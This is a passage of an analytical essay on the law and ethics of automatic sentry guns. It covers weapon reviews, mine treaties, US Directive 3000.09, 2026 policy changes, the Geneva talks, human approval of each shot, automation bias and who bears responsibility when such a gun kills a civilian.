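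It is less clear what should happen when the gun had an automatic mode from the start but nobody used it. The army could argue that it has modified nothing. That argument is good if the first review covered automatic fire at people, in that kind of place, with that target profile. It is poor if the reviewers saw a brochure that described only warnings and operator-approved fire, because the expected use has changed even though the gun hasn't. Article 36 also covers new methods of warfare, and an army that lets a gun pick human targets for the first time has arguably adopted one.

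A careful government would therefore have each review list the firing modes, target profiles and surroundings it covers, and give the officer at the post a copy. The officer would need permission for anything outside the list. No treaty requires this. Each government reviews its own weapons, few publish the results, and no outside body has the authority to rule that a government's lawyers were wrong.

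### When a tripwire turns a weapon into a mine

Mine law already distinguishes between a weapon that a soldier fires and one that the victim sets off. The Ottawa Convention of 1997 bans anti-personnel mines, defined as those designed to explode because of the "presence, proximity or contact of a person". The M18 Claymore is a curved block of explosive that throws about 700 steel balls in one direction. A soldier may fire one with a hand-held switch without breaking the convention, but attaching a tripwire makes it a prohibited mine. Spider's battlefield override raised the same problem, and the Army dropped the override.

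A sentry gun that switches from operator-approved to automatic fire makes a similar change, but the convention does not clearly cover it, because a mine is a munition that explodes, whereas a machine gun fires bullets and stays where it is. A supporter of the ban could reply that the victim sets off the gun by walking up to it, which is what the drafters objected to. But a sentry gun can give a warning, and an operator can switch it off. It also leaves nothing in the soil that could kill a child twenty years after the war, a danger that was one of the main reasons for the ban. The gun's defenders probably have the better argument about the convention's wording, and their case on its purpose would be stronger if the gun could reliably tell a soldier from a child.

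An older set of mine rules, Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), also covers countries that never joined the Ottawa Convention, including the United States, Russia, Israel and South Korea. It lets forces use a directional device, such as a tripwired Claymore, for up to 72 hours without fencing and marking the area. The unit that placed the device must be right beside it, and soldiers must watch the area to keep civilians out.

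These conditions would suit automatic fire at people fairly well. They limit the danger to a short period and require someone to keep civilians away, whereas the border order runs for weeks and relies on a recording. An army could adopt them for its sentry guns without waiting for a treaty.

Governments can also leave treaties. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, gave notice that they were withdrawing from the Ottawa Convention, citing the threat of a Russian attack. The withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. Ukraine announced that it was suspending the convention, although the treaty has no provision for suspension, and a country that withdraws during a war remains bound until the war ends.

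The withdrawals make sentry guns much easier to defend, because a gun's maker can now compare it with a minefield. Before, a critic in Helsinki could compare an automatic gun with a lawful alternative, such as a Claymore that a soldier fires.

### What the American directive requires

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023. It is among the most detailed public policies on the subject, and is best known for requiring designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

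American officials told a UN meeting in 2018 that the appropriate level of human judgment varies with the weapon and the circumstances, and that people can exercise that judgment by deciding when, where and why to use a weapon, without controlling each shot by hand. On that reading, an officer who switches a well-tested gun to automatic fire for one hour, in a valley that everyone has fled, may have used enough judgment for every shot in that hour, but an officer who leaves the same gun in automatic mode beside a farm track until the end of the month probably hasn't.

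This directive requires a weapon to finish its engagements within the intended time and area, or else stop or ask an operator, and it requires tests of both limits. For the gun at the border post, "until 30 November" is a sort of time limit, but only if the officer meant the gun to choose targets alone for that long.

Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials twice, before formal development and again before fielding. Before development, the reviewers are the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. The reviewers look at the tests, the safeguards against failure and tampering, the training, and the legal review. When the military need is urgent, the Deputy Secretary of Defense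 can waive all of these requirements except the legal review.

Guns are exempt from senior approval if they engage only targets an operator has selected and have no automatic mode. If such a gun is mounted on an unmanned platform and loses its communications link, it must not start choosing new targets by itself.

The exemption closest to a sentry robot covers the static defence of manned installations. It applies to an operator-supervised weapon used for local defence against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle one at a time. The weapon may select only materiel targets, meaning equipment such as rockets and drones. The 2012 version set the same limit more bluntly by ruling out the selection of humans as targets.

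An American base is exempt from seeking the under secretaries' approval to field a gun that automatically shoots down drones. The exemption does not apply if the gun will fire automatically at people on foot, guard an unmanned post or operate without supervision. A pickup with people inside is a harder case, because the exemption does not mention occupied vehicles.

None of this bans automatic fire at people. Senior officials may approve it, and they need not announce that they have done so.

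### Which changes start the process again

The directive is more specific about changes to a weapon than about judgment. If a weapon is changed after its operational tests, the directive calls for further checks that the safety features still work. Engineers rerun the old tests on the new software and look for new "operating states" and new ways to move between states. They must test each new or revised state separately, and may have to retest the whole weapon if the paths between states change.

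A sentry gun's states might be watching, warning, awaiting approval and firing. If the gun can fire only with an operator's approval, every path to firing passes through the approval state. Adding an automatic mode creates a path straight from warning to firing. Under the directive, this is a large change to the weapon, even though it may require only a very small change to the code.

A variant of an approved weapon also needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those the officials approved. People could disagree about what counts as "substantially". The answers below apply a reasonable reading of these rules and the ICRC's guide to an American sentry gun that has passed its reviews.

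| Change | New legal review? | New tests? | New senior review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The maker adds automatic fire at people | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The maker replaces the recognition software | If it alters how the gun selects targets | Yes | If the algorithms differ substantially |
| Staff delete the "long object" condition | Probably | Yes | If the set of targets differs substantially |
| The army moves the gun from an empty desert to a farming valley | Probably | Yes | Probably |
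| Staff move the line on the map by five metres | No | A brief check | No |
| An officer selects automatic fire, which the earlier reviews covered | No | No | No |

The change in the last row matters most to the shepherd, and it could happen at two in the morning without reopening any review. By approving the mode, the senior officials let somebody much more junior decide later whether to use it. Only the rules of engagement and the commander's orders govern that decision, which is why Deveraux wants separate rules on release authority. The officials could also make their approval conditional, for example by allowing automatic fire at people only when a brigade commander has released it for a stated number of hours.

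### American policy since April 2026

In April 2026, without telling the public, the Pentagon approved a new edition of its joint targeting doctrine, the manual on how American forces decide what to attack. Bloomberg News obtained the document and described it in June, in a report carried by NDTV. A new chapter on the future of targeting envisions a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". According to the chapter, the armed forces may need "completely autonomous systems" because of the speed of future warfare and rivals' progress in AI.

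On a sentry gun, that would be a move from operator-approved to operator-supervised fire. But the chapter describes what may come, and a targeting manual does not replace the reviews in Directive 3000.09. The manual also warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, which it does not supply. It leaves commanders responsible for compliance with the law of war and the rules of engagement. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". This can be true of the present even if the chapter is right about the future. Outsiders can't check much more than that, because the latest public edition of the manual dates from 2018.

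That same June, President Trump signed a memorandum telling the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. According to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026), the memorandum requires an updated directive on autonomous weapons that accounts for AI's rapidly changing capabilities. It also directs the Pentagon to adopt AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon had 90 days to update the directive.

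The 90 days ran out in September. No new directive seems to have become public by early December, so nobody outside the government can say whether the department missed the deadline, finished a new text and withheld it, or made changes too small to notice. A 2023 law requires the Secretary of Defense to tell the defence committees of Congress within 30 days of any change to the directive, which makes it harder to keep a rewrite secret for long. The directive's 2023 text remains the best guide to the rules.

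The most important thing to check in any new text is whether the exemption for manned installations still contains the word "materiel". If the department removed it, a base commander could receive guns that shoot people automatically and that no senior official had reviewed. The list of changes that require a new review matters nearly as much, because a shorter list would make reassignment easier.

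The department is also creating an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on 30 September (The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*). A memo of 30 November requires Project Agincourt, the team assigned to set up the command, to nominate a commander by 7 January and have the command partly working by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

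The command does not exist yet, and accounts differ on what creating it would require. Vincent writes that Congress must authorise a new combatant command. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026) states that the President may create the command under existing powers and notify Congress within 60 days, though the budget and purchasing powers that Hegseth wants may need legislation. The fallback in the November memo is for the secretary to delegate whatever authority he already has.

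The command's approved mission, as Vincent quotes it, is to build and sustain cheap unmanned systems quickly and in quantity. It does not include approving fire. But Greenberg Traurig notes that the office running the project can already influence testing priorities, and is to develop a purchasing process that emphasises rapid testing and fielding. Its staff will therefore be under pressure to deliver guns by a fixed date while also influencing how long the tests take, which is a good reason for the senior reviewers to stay outside the office.

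### When the supplier sets a limit

A company can also set limits on automatic killing. Anthropic supplied its AI model, Claude, to the Pentagon's classified networks, and the armed forces used it in operations against Iran. According to AP, the company wanted its contract to guarantee that the military would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons or to surveil Americans. Hegseth insisted that the company allow any use the Pentagon considered lawful.

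Neither side gave way. Trump tried to stop all federal agencies from using Claude, and Hegseth tried to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, a designation meant to protect national security systems from sabotage by foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued. NDTV reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that humans should make the final decision to use force.

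The Pentagon has a respectable case for its position on who should decide. Voters can remove a government that sets bad rules for its guns, but not a company's chief executive, and a commander would not want to discover during an attack that a supplier's lawyers had ruled out a firing mode. The company's case is strongest on reliability, because software can be unreliable even when its use is lawful, and a maker usually knows better than the buyer where its product fails. Makers of ordinary machinery routinely state what their products are unfit for.

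A sentry gun is unlikely to use a language model to decide when to fire, but recognition software also comes from suppliers, and a similar contract could cover that. An army that bought the software for warning people would have to go back to the supplier before using it to select people to kill. This would reopen the question when the directive might not, as in the last row of the table. But the safeguard would be fragile, because the supplier may have no way of seeing what happens on a secret network, a rival may sell similar software without the clause, and the two parties can rewrite the contract by agreement at any time.

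### Two more years in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons for more than a decade. The talks take place in a Group of Governmental Experts, which any member state can join and which decides by consensus. From 2024 to 2026, the group met for 30 days in all to draft elements of a possible agreement.

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft, characterises a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. Like the American definition, this wording covers a Super aEgis II even if its owner never uses automatic mode. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement with Amnesty International and the coalition Stop Killer Robots, describes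 weapons that select and engage targets "based on sensor processing rather than human input". This covers the same gun only when its automatic mode is on.

The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented it a week later at a preparatory meeting, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He listed its elements as a characterisation of the weapons, a requirement for control and human judgment, measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, and measures on responsibility. People must also be able to understand how a weapon will behave in different circumstances. If governments took this last element seriously, it would apply directly to changes in a gun's orders, because an officer who moves the gun or loosens its target profile has changed the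 circumstances.

The agreed wording may not require much. Turkey's delegate said that "control" and "human judgment" create no new legal standard and do not call for constant direct human control, according to another United Nations transcript. Russia agreed that human control is important but wanted each state to choose its form. Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Under the Turkish and Russian readings, an army could claim to comply whether it had a person watching every screen or only a general who had approved the settings months earlier.

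The ICRC (2026) proposed a much firmer rule in a working paper for the group's final session. It would ban autonomous weapons that are designed or used to target humans directly, and limit the rest to targeting objects that are military objectives by nature.

The words "or used" matter most for a sentry gun because they would make it unlawful to put the gun in automatic mode against people, whatever its designers had intended. An officer could not lawfully make that change, even with a review's approval. Operator-approved fire would remain lawful if it met the other rules. The words "by nature" would also protect most drivers. A tank is a military objective by nature, but a farmer's pickup becomes one only through its use, for example when fighters load it with explosives, which the gun's sensors can't see. It is less clear whether an ordinary camera drone with a grenade taped underneath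 would be a military objective by nature.

The obvious drawback is that a post could not use automatic fire against a mass assault on foot. A government that fears such an assault, as South Korea's does, would have to rely on operators, obstacles and soldiers.

The states that build or use these guns have mostly resisted new binding rules:

- South Korea joined the United States and several allies in 2023 in proposing draft articles that would ban weapons incapable of lawful use and otherwise build on existing law. It has tended to favour non-binding agreements, and hosted a summit on military AI in 2024 that produced one.
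- Israel argues that existing law is sufficient and that autonomous weapons might reduce harm to civilians.
- Russia told the September meeting that it saw no convincing case for additional restrictions or bans, and that these weapons had big advantages under humanitarian law.
- The United States opposed a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban, according to a Swiss news report that the Lausanne law professor Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, relayed.

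In late 2025 the United Nations General Assembly called on CCW members to complete the elements with a view to future negotiations. Israel, Russia and the United States were among the few that voted against. By the time the CCW's review conference met in Geneva on 16 November 2026, nearly 100 countries had spoken in favour of negotiating a binding ban, Ziegler reported. Seven of them, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed starting negotiations.

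The talks ran into the early hours of Saturday 21 November. All 128 members had to agree, and because some objected to the word "negotiate", they settled on "elaborate". AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) quotes the conference president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, who announced the elaboration of an international instrument over the next two years. He hoped the work would establish which weapons international humanitarian law forbids and which ones states could regulate rather than ban.

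The Swiss foreign ministry called this a significant step forward. Governments now have a mandate to draft a text, but they have not promised to make it binding. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had set 2026 as the deadline for launching negotiations, and campaigners called the mandate watered down. The consensus rule that weakened this mandate will also apply to the final text, so a ban on targeting people would need either the agreement of Russia and the United States or a separate treaty without them. The Ottawa Convention is a separate treaty of this kind, made after CCW members failed to agree on a ban on mines.

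## Whether each shot needs a human decision

Until governments agree on a treaty, the law gives armies broad freedom to use automatic fire. An officer who is allowed to select it still has to decide whether doing so is right. Robert Work, the former deputy defense secretary, and Brennan Deveraux, the Army strategist who proposed the commander's checklist, think people can make all the necessary judgments before a weapon starts looking for targets. Their opponents think a person has to consider each human being the weapon is about to kill.

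### Judging in advance

Work and Deveraux put their case in different words, but it comes to this:

1. People design the weapon, choose what it may attack, decide where and when it operates, and switch it on.
2. Someone who makes these choices with enough information exercises human judgment over the force that follows.
3. One lawful decision can cover many engagements, as long as they stay within the limits that person set.
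4. So nobody has to approve each shot.

Deveraux relies heavily on the fact that people design, place and switch on every sentry gun. He dislikes the phrases "in the loop" and "on the loop" because they describe only the last moments before a shot. He would redraw the loop to include design, planning and placement, so that no weapon could count as outside human control. But if every weapon is under human control by definition, that description won't help an officer decide whether to leave a gun on overnight. Edward Briney used his judgment at every step in setting up his spring gun, which still shot a man who had come for old jars.

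Work's principles require whoever authorises a weapon to know enough about its performance, the intended target and the surroundings, including whether noncombatants are present. The weapon may then finish the attack on its own, within limits of law, space and time. His example is an air-dropped dispenser that steers itself over a group of vehicles and releases 40 small munitions called skeets, each of which picks out a vehicle and attacks it within seconds. Approving each attack separately would take 40 operators. Work also warns that commanders who had to supervise every step might turn to unguided weapons, which could do more harm to bystanders.

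This is convincing for the skeets, because someone has already found a particular group of vehicles and decided to destroy it, and little will change in the few seconds before the skeets hit. A sentry gun in automatic mode waits for people nobody has found yet. Work draws the same distinction. He classes skeets as semi-autonomous because a person picks the target group before activating them, whereas an autonomous weapon picks its target afterwards. The skeets show that one decision can cover 40 attacks, but not that it can cover an attack on someone the officer has never seen. A better precedent for the sentry gun would be a weapon that also waits for targets nobody has found yet.

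### The sea mine

Both men cite the Mark 60 CAPTOR, an American deep-water mine that released a torpedo when it heard a submarine. According to Deveraux, it was meant to keep Soviet submarines out of the gap between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom. Once the mine was armed, nobody chose which submarine it attacked, or when. If the US Navy accepted this for about two decades, perhaps it is too late to insist on human approval for every attack.

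Experts disagree about whether mines are autonomous. T. X. Hammes, a researcher at the US National Defense University, argued in 2018 on The Cove, an Australian Army website, that even an old-fashioned mine is "essentially autonomous", because it kills without anyone deciding on that death. People choose its trigger and position beforehand, so he prefers to say that a human "starts the loop". In *Army of None*, Scharre puts mines in a lower class because they can't move or search for targets and have very limited means of "deciding" whether to go off.

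Scharre and Horowitz set ordinary mines apart as simple, predictable and immobile, but make an exception for torpedo mines such as CAPTOR, which in effect select and engage targets on their own. Scharre and Hammes therefore agree about CAPTOR and differ only over mines that explode where they lie. The Pentagon's directive excludes all mines, so officially CAPTOR was never an autonomous weapon. A sentry gun stays in one place like an ordinary mine, but it is more like CAPTOR because it can kill at a kilometre or more and its software distinguishes one arrival from another.

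Whether the gun is called autonomous matters very little, though, because CAPTOR was tolerable mainly for its location, far below any civilians. Its detection system was also meant to ignore the sound of friendly submarines, according to the VP-4 Association's *Mk 60 Captor Mine*. At the border post, by contrast, farmers live nearby, a shepherd's staff looks like a rifle, and a returning soldier may have lost his beacon.

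The land mine is a closer match for those surroundings, and most governments have banned the kind that targets people. Hammes replies that a smart mine, which is designed to tell combatants from others, should hurt fewer bystanders than an ordinary one. That is a good reason to prefer such a machine to a minefield, but the officer at the post is choosing between the machine and a guard with binoculars.

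*Navigating the Minefield* (Bell, 2025), a US Army War College paper, draws on landmines too, along with unrestricted submarine warfare and "signature" drone strikes. In a signature strike, the attackers don't know who the target is and go by a pattern of behaviour. People approved those strikes one by one, which is a reason to doubt that human approval of each shot is enough.

### How long a decision lasts

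The claim that one decision can cover later engagements is weakest when the order runs for weeks. On 2 November the officer at the border post had in mind that hardly anyone but attackers crossed at night, that patrols came home with working beacons, and that the ceasefire was shaky. Suppose each day brings a 2% chance that one of these facts stops being true. The chance that they all still hold after t days is then 0.98 to the power t. The table compares this with the deep sea, where the daily chance might be 0.01%.

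| Time since the decision | Border strip | Deep sea |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 98% | 99.99% |
| 7 days | 87% | 99.9% |
| 28 days | 57% | 99.7% |
| 90 days | 16% | 99.1% |

Both rates are invented, but they illustrate why an order that stays in force for a long time can be acceptable in one place and reckless in another. CAPTOR could wait for months because civilians were not going to move onto the sea floor. On land, worry about long missions helped to keep the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System out of service.

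Work and Deveraux can answer that orders may cover only a short time and a small area, and neither defends a month of automatic fire beside a farm track. Deveraux imagines an "aerial minefield" of hovering munitions that attack only armoured or tracked vehicles inside set boundaries, and that a commander can switch off to let neutral traffic through. He also expects the first autonomous weapons to operate well away from friendly troops and civilians.

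This is a good reply, but it implies that designing and placing the gun carefully isn't enough. Somebody also has to keep checking whether the order still suits the place, and they must check more often if each order lasts for less time. If each order lasted an hour, the officer at the post would renew it 12 times a night, or 4,380 times a year, nearly always while looking at an empty field. The software in the earlier example flags about 12 people a year, so approving each shot would mean about 12 decisions a year, each with a person on the screen. An alarm could wake the operator for them.

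In an assault, though, 200 attackers might cross the strip in ten minutes. An operator approving each shot would have to decide every three seconds, while a single one-hour order would cover them all. Hammes, a firm defender of autonomous weapons, thinks people are too slow to stop a missile attack, but he calls having a human in the loop the "only acceptable system" when speed isn't important. A person takes well over two minutes to walk from the ditch to the wire, so by Hammes's standard a quiet border post needs an operator's approval for each shot.

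### What somebody watching might notice

The case for approving every shot can also be set out in steps:

1. Whether it is right to kill someone depends on facts about that person at that moment.
2. Nobody can write an order that foresees every fact that might matter.
3. Only a person looking at the case can notice the unforeseen facts and decide how much they matter.
4. So a person must decide on each shot.

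In *Army of None*, Scharre recalls being with a small team of US Army Rangers in the mountains on the Afghan border in 2004. A girl of about five or six with some goats walked slowly around them, and they realised afterwards that she had been reporting their position by radio. Taliban fighters soon followed. Scharre believes the law of war would have allowed his team to shoot her as someone taking part in the fighting, but nobody suggested it.

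The Rangers handled the encounter with the girl and her goats without a specific rule for it. A programmer who heard the story could tell the machine never to shoot children, but the next unforeseen situation would need another exception, and each exception would be added only after someone had been harmed.

This argument for human approval depends on how often surprises happen and how well the operator can see them. It is weak on the sea floor. Better software may weaken it on land too, since a program that can describe a scene in words could report oddities that a list of conditions would miss. And an operator who sees only a warm blob at 150 metres won't notice that it is a child. The argument therefore supports having a good camera and a telephone line to the village as much as it supports having an approval button.

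### Dignity

Some critics would object to automatic fire even if the gun never made a mistake. Peter Asaro's philosophy paper *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012) and a 2013 report by Christof Heyns, then the UN's investigator of unlawful killings, both argue that no one should be killed unless a human being has deliberated about whether to kill them.

George Orwell wrote about seeing an enemy soldier in the Spanish Civil War run along the top of a trench, half dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell had come to Spain to shoot Fascists and could lawfully have shot this one. He didn't, partly because a man holding up his trousers seemed so plainly a fellow human being. Target profiles for sentry robots don't account for details like this.

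Hammes replies in the Atlantic Council's *Autonomous weapons are the moral choice* (2023) that being killed by a machine is no less dignified than being killed by a soldier who is tired, angry or prejudiced. He is probably right about the victim's experience, but Asaro and Heyns can answer that their concern is what the killer owes the victim. The angry soldier failed in his duty to consider the person in front of him, whereas an automatic gun lets an army kill with nobody in a position to do that duty.

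Artillery is a problem for this answer, because gunners who fire at a map reference don't consider each person under the shell, and few people think shelling soldiers is wrong for that reason alone. Sparrow responds in *Robots and Respect* that the charge of disrespect is strongest if the robot itself does the killing. If the robot is only a tool that soldiers use to kill, whether using it is disrespectful depends largely on convention, as with the treatment of the dead. He still thinks this is enough to justify a ban, though someone from a society with other conventions might not.

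The political theorists Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz, in *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023), worry less about single shots than about systematic killing. They take up an older fear, from the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the philosopher Günther Anders, that replacing people with technology makes killing more dispassionate and leads to more of it. If they are right, adding an operator may not help much, because the operator can become part of the same system. An engineering student mentioned in the Dakota Digital Academy's *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* drew a deliberately ironic conclusion from a similar worry. He argued that if killing by remote control dulls an operator's moral sense, the cure might be to remove the operator. An army could instead give the operator a better picture and fewer guns to watch.

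Dignity is the only one of these reasons that would still apply if the gun were perfectly accurate, but it is also the easiest to doubt. A reader who finds it unconvincing can still want an operator at the border post because of the risk to the farmers.

### Approval that is only a click

Human approval is no safeguard if the operator approves every request. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking it. An operator with this bias may approve a wrong request, such as one to fire at a shepherd, or miss something the machine hasn't pointed out, such as a patrol lying behind a bank.

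Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both errors in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). They gave students a simulated flying task with instruments that were always right, and gave half of them a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report a problem, students with it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

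*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), by Colin Holbrook and colleagues, reports an experiment closer to a sentry's work. Participants saw a quick series of aerial pictures marked as showing enemies or civilians. They then saw one picture again without its mark, said whether it showed enemies or civilians, and heard a robot's opinion. They could then change their answer, and chose whether to fire a missile. The robot's opinions were random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their answer about 58% of the time in a laboratory version with 135 students, and about 67% of the time in an online version with 423 people. Their initial answers were right about 70% of the time, and their final answers about half the time.

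People's experience with AI seems to affect how much they rely on its advice. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from a human analyst or an AI. People who knew almost nothing about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew a lot. A one-day course for operators might therefore make them more likely to over-rely on AI.

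The participants in these studies were mostly students and members of the public, and they knew nobody would die. Real operators may take more care, or they may take less after many false alarms. The Patriot crews of 2003 had far more training than the participants, and they also trusted what their screens showed.

Still, biased human approval is better than none. Suppose the operator at the border post at first rightly doubts the machine about all ten harmless people it flags in a year, but then gives way 58% of the time, as Holbrook's students did. About six people die, whereas automatic fire would kill all ten. That is still dreadful, but an operator with two minutes and a zoom lens should do better than a student who saw a picture briefly.

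In a later experiment, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues found that two people working together made as many of these errors as one person alone. Training people about automation bias made them less likely to follow wrong instructions, but no better at spotting what the machine had missed. In 2009, Lu Wang, Greg Jamieson and Justin Hollands tested a combat identification aid that, like the beacon check on the border gun, could confirm a friend but labelled everyone else "unknown". Their 24 participants relied on it more sensibly when they knew how often "unknown" was misleading. The border post could provide similar information by printing "about five in six are harmless" above each request to fire.

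Armies can also make human approval meaningless by rushing it. In 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* reported on Lavender, a system that marked men in Gaza as suspected militants. The magazine's anonymous sources, all Israeli intelligence officers, said they often spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the target was male. They said they did this even though they knew the system was wrong about 10% of the time. The army disputed this and said analysts had to examine each target independently. If the officers' account is accurate, they used hardly any judgment in approving each attack.

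### Centaurs and minotaurs

Scharre has compared people working with weapons to centaurs, with a human head directing a powerful animal body. In *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs* (2023), Robert Sparrow and Adam Henschke expect many future teams to resemble minotaurs, which have an animal's head on a human body, with an AI directing people. Computers already do much of the thinking involved in combat well, while robots still struggle with rough ground and stairs. Sparrow and Henschke think giving some command functions to AI would help prevent friendly fire and keep more soldiers alive.

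A sentry gun's console can make its operator part of a "minotaur", a team in which the machine directs the human, even if nobody planned it. The software picks the track, frames the picture, labels the object as a rifle, sounds the alarm and starts a countdown, and the operator only presses the button. An inspector could test for this by checking whether the operator is free to swing the camera elsewhere, ask for more time, telephone the village, or refuse without having to explain. If the gun fires when the countdown ends without a response, the army has in effect chosen operator-supervised fire.

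Deveraux uses the minotaur and automation bias to support his own view. He reasons that if people can't do much once a defensive system is running, their important work must come before they activate it. This follows when a missile is seconds away, but not at the border post, where the army can slow the process down by having the gun wait.

### What would make control meaningful

Campaigners want "meaningful human control" over weapons, a phrase the group Article 36 brought into the debate in 2013. Deveraux explains it as human involvement throughout an attack and describes the American phrase, "appropriate human judgment", as looser. Some diplomats have complained that both phrases are too vague to use.

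The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven offered something more exact in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They set two conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system's behaviour has to respond to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons.
- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or using the system has to understand what it can do and recognise their own moral responsibility for it.

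If the man in the strip is a farmer, the officer would not want the gun to fire. If it fires anyway because neither the software nor a hurried operator can tell that he is a farmer, it fails the tracking condition, even if the operator pressed "approve". A gun that shoots only at missiles over an empty sea could meet the condition without anyone approving its shots. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore don't require a human decision for every shot, but at the border post an attentive operator may be the only part of the system that can recognise a farmer and withhold fire.

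### Whether anyone is responsible

Tracing asks for a person who is responsible, and Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that for some weapons there is none. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is wrong to fight with a weapon unless someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. A sufficiently autonomous weapon learns and makes choices that its makers and users can't predict or control.
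3. It is unfair to blame the programmers for such a choice, especially if they warned the army that the weapon might make mistakes.
4. It is unfair to blame the commander, who didn't make the choice and couldn't control it.
5. Nobody can hold the machine responsible, because it can't suffer and so can't be punished.
6. So it is wrong to fight with such a weapon.

Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. Sparrow compares the weapon to a child soldier, who acts too independently for his commander to control him fully but is too young to take the blame.

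Hammes thinks the ordinary rules are enough, since they already make commanders answer for their forces and operators for their weapons. Work adds that people who use a weapon whose behaviour is uncertain must take responsibility for that uncertainty too. Sparrow could reply that an army can always name someone to punish, but this doesn't make the punishment fair. That seems right if the army misled the commander about the weapon. It is much less persuasive if the commander knew the gun would occasionally shoot the wrong person and switched it on anyway, because he chose to take that risk, even if he didn't select the person who was shot.

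Other philosophers doubt that one person has to bear all the responsibility. Marcus Schulzke argued in 2013 that it can be shared among the developers, commanders and civilian leaders who shaped what the weapon did. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), compare weapons with bridges. Society decides how reliable a bridge must be, and engineers who fail to meet that standard are to blame. If a bridge meets the standard and still collapses, perhaps nobody is to blame, and people accept this for the sake of having bridges. The farmers below the post might object that, unlike people who use a bridge, they don't benefit from the gun.

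Sparrow was writing about weapons far more independent than a gun with eight conditions, but there can also be no one responsible for what a perfectly predictable machine does.

### Three officers and a farmer

Captain Adler writes the border order, which requires an operator to approve fire. After an ambush a week later, Major Brandt switches the gun to automatic fire and deletes the "long object" condition. Lieutenant Costa is on watch at nine in the evening on 20 November when an empty-handed farmer crosses the ditch, looking for a calf. The gun plays its warning, but the farmer is rather deaf and keeps walking. The gun kills him 20 seconds later.

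| Officer | What the officer knew | What the officer didn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Adler | Farmers sometimes cross after dark | That anyone would select automatic fire |
| Brandt | The gun would fire at anyone who kept coming | That farmers cross after dark |
| Costa | The man on the screen was carrying nothing | That the gun no longer needed to detect a long object |

Costa could have pressed "stop", but he expected the gun to hold its fire. The gun followed its settings exactly, so Sparrow's premise about unpredictable machines doesn't apply. But no officer knew everything that made the death likely. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this kind of situation the problem of many hands.

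Brandt bears most of the blame. He removed two protections at once, set no end date and didn't make sure the watch knew. Not knowing about the farmers is a poor excuse, because he could have phoned Adler and asked. Adler is responsible for little, because under his order an operator would have made the decision, but he should have written down what he knew about the farmers.

Costa shares the blame if his console showed the new settings and he hadn't read them. If it didn't show them, he had 20 seconds to discover that the order had changed, and punishing him would mean punishing the officer who was easiest to find. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls an operator in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that is built to absorb the impact of a crash.

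So Hammes is right that someone can be held responsible for this death. But an investigator could trace it to Brandt only if the army had kept a record of his change and of what each officer had been told; otherwise, the obvious suspect would be whoever was on watch.

Suppose Brandt had deleted the condition but left operator approval on. Costa would have had to press a button to kill the farmer, who was empty-handed and looking around for something, and the farmer would probably have lived. If Costa had pressed it anyway, most of the blame would be his, unless the console had labelled the farmer an attacker and the army had trained Costa to believe the label. In that case, a good share of the blame would belong to the people who wrote the label and the training. Brandt might still prefer operator approval for a worse reason, which is that the shot would be attributed to Costa.
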